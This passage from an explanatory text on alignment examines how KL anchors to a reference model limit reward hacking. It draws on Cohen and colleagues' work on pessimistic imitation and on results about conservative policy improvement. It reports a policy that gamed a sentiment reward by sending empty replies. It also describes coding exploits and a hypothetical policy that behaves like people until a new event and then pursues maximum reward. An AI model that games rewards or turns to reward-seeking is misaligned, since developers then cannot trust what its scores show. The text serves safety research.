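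A KL anchor also preserves behavior that the proxy does not measure, such as refusals and general skills. The experiments on gradient regularization tested performance on the training task, so they do not show whether the method could replace the KL penalty that limited emergent misalignment. The method's formula also has no reference margin, so the method would restrain a change on a disagreement pair only if the reward were sharp there.

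### A reference model in an unfamiliar situation

Even a uniform KL anchor may offer little protection in situations unfamiliar to the reference model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a language model's reference policy is only an imitation of people whose behavior the developer trusts. In such situations, a careful imitator can't rule out actions that those people would never take. If the imitator gives such an action a probability of 1%, a policy that always takes it has a KL divergence of only 4.6 nats from the imitator, but an infinite divergence from the people.

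A general version of this result has been proved for an ideal Bayesian predictor, which includes every computable explanation of the data and gives shorter ones more weight. For any account of how people behave, there is a slightly longer one in which they behave the same way until some new event occurs and then pursue maximum reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish between the two. If the reward-seeking account is 20 bits longer, the predictor gives it about a millionth of the weight of the original. A policy that follows it after the event therefore has a KL divergence from the predictor of at most about 14 nats, however safely the people behaved.

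More training data makes simple, unprecedented events rarer, but it raises the safe KL budget extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit, and the budget grows with that complexity.

Real language models are not ideal predictors, so the paper also includes an experiment. A policy was trained to play a teacher in conversation with a student, played by the Mixtral base model, and was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. Its total KL divergence from the same base model was limited to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. With 20 nats, the policy learned to send empty replies. The student then sent empty replies too, which the sentiment scorer rated as neutral, higher than many real replies would score. Most of the divergence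 came at the start, because once the transcript contained several empty replies, the base model also assigned a higher probability to more of them. GPT-3.5 judged the untrained teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat policy and 89% with the 20-nat policy.

A budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens averages only 0.08 nats per token, which looks like a tight anchor. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a 10-nat budget and rose with a 20-nat budget. They therefore advise developers to track total divergence instead of the average per token.

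Their argument is also a reason for concern about penalties that weaken when the reference model is uncertain, such as the one Vassoyan and colleagues tested on addition. A model may be uncertain because several continuations are equally good or because its training data contained nothing similar. In the second case, the full penalty is already weak, and a rule based only on entropy would weaken it further.

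As a remedy, they propose a pessimistic imitator, which considers every plausible explanation of human behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose three explanations give an action probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and give the only alternative 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The imitator assigns 0.7 and 0.1, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If one of the plausible explanations is correct, a KL limit to this imitator is at least as strict as a limit to the people themselves. A disagreement pair would then get a weaker anchor only if every plausible explanation allowed the preferred response. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation for a large model, so the proposal has no experimental results.

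### What caution costs

Staying close to the reference policy hurts performance when that policy is bad. In randomly generated environments with a poor baseline, Laroche and colleagues found that ordinary learning was safer than SPIBB and performed better on average. SPIBB was too conservative with small datasets and caught up only with larger ones. With a very good baseline the result reversed, and only the SPIBB methods had acceptable worst cases. A developer therefore needs some idea of how good the reference model is on a group of prompts before choosing how closely to follow it there.

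Imitation also limits what a system can achieve. In a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter objects that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Participants also debate whether rewards generalize better than behavior. One argument is that anyone who can extrapolate past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behavior to it too. The counterargument is that rewards generalize further because people can recognize a good outcome, such as a cure for malaria, even if the steps toward it look nothing like their own behavior. Cohen and colleagues accept part of the objection, saying that their approach gives up the best possible performance and aims for decent superhuman performance without catastrophe.

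In the mathematics example, the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.1%, so a rule that requires ten examples needs about 10,000 samples before it allows any learning. A moderate anchor would produce examples much sooner. At β = 0.1, the policy gives the correct answer 13% of the time, so 100 responses would contain about 13 examples for a person or a stricter checker to examine. For the coding prompt, 100 responses would contain about 13 exploits. After checking them, a developer could loosen the anchor on the mathematics prompt and keep it on the coding prompt. This would require another round of sampling and checking, during which the mathematics answers would still be wrong 87% of the time.
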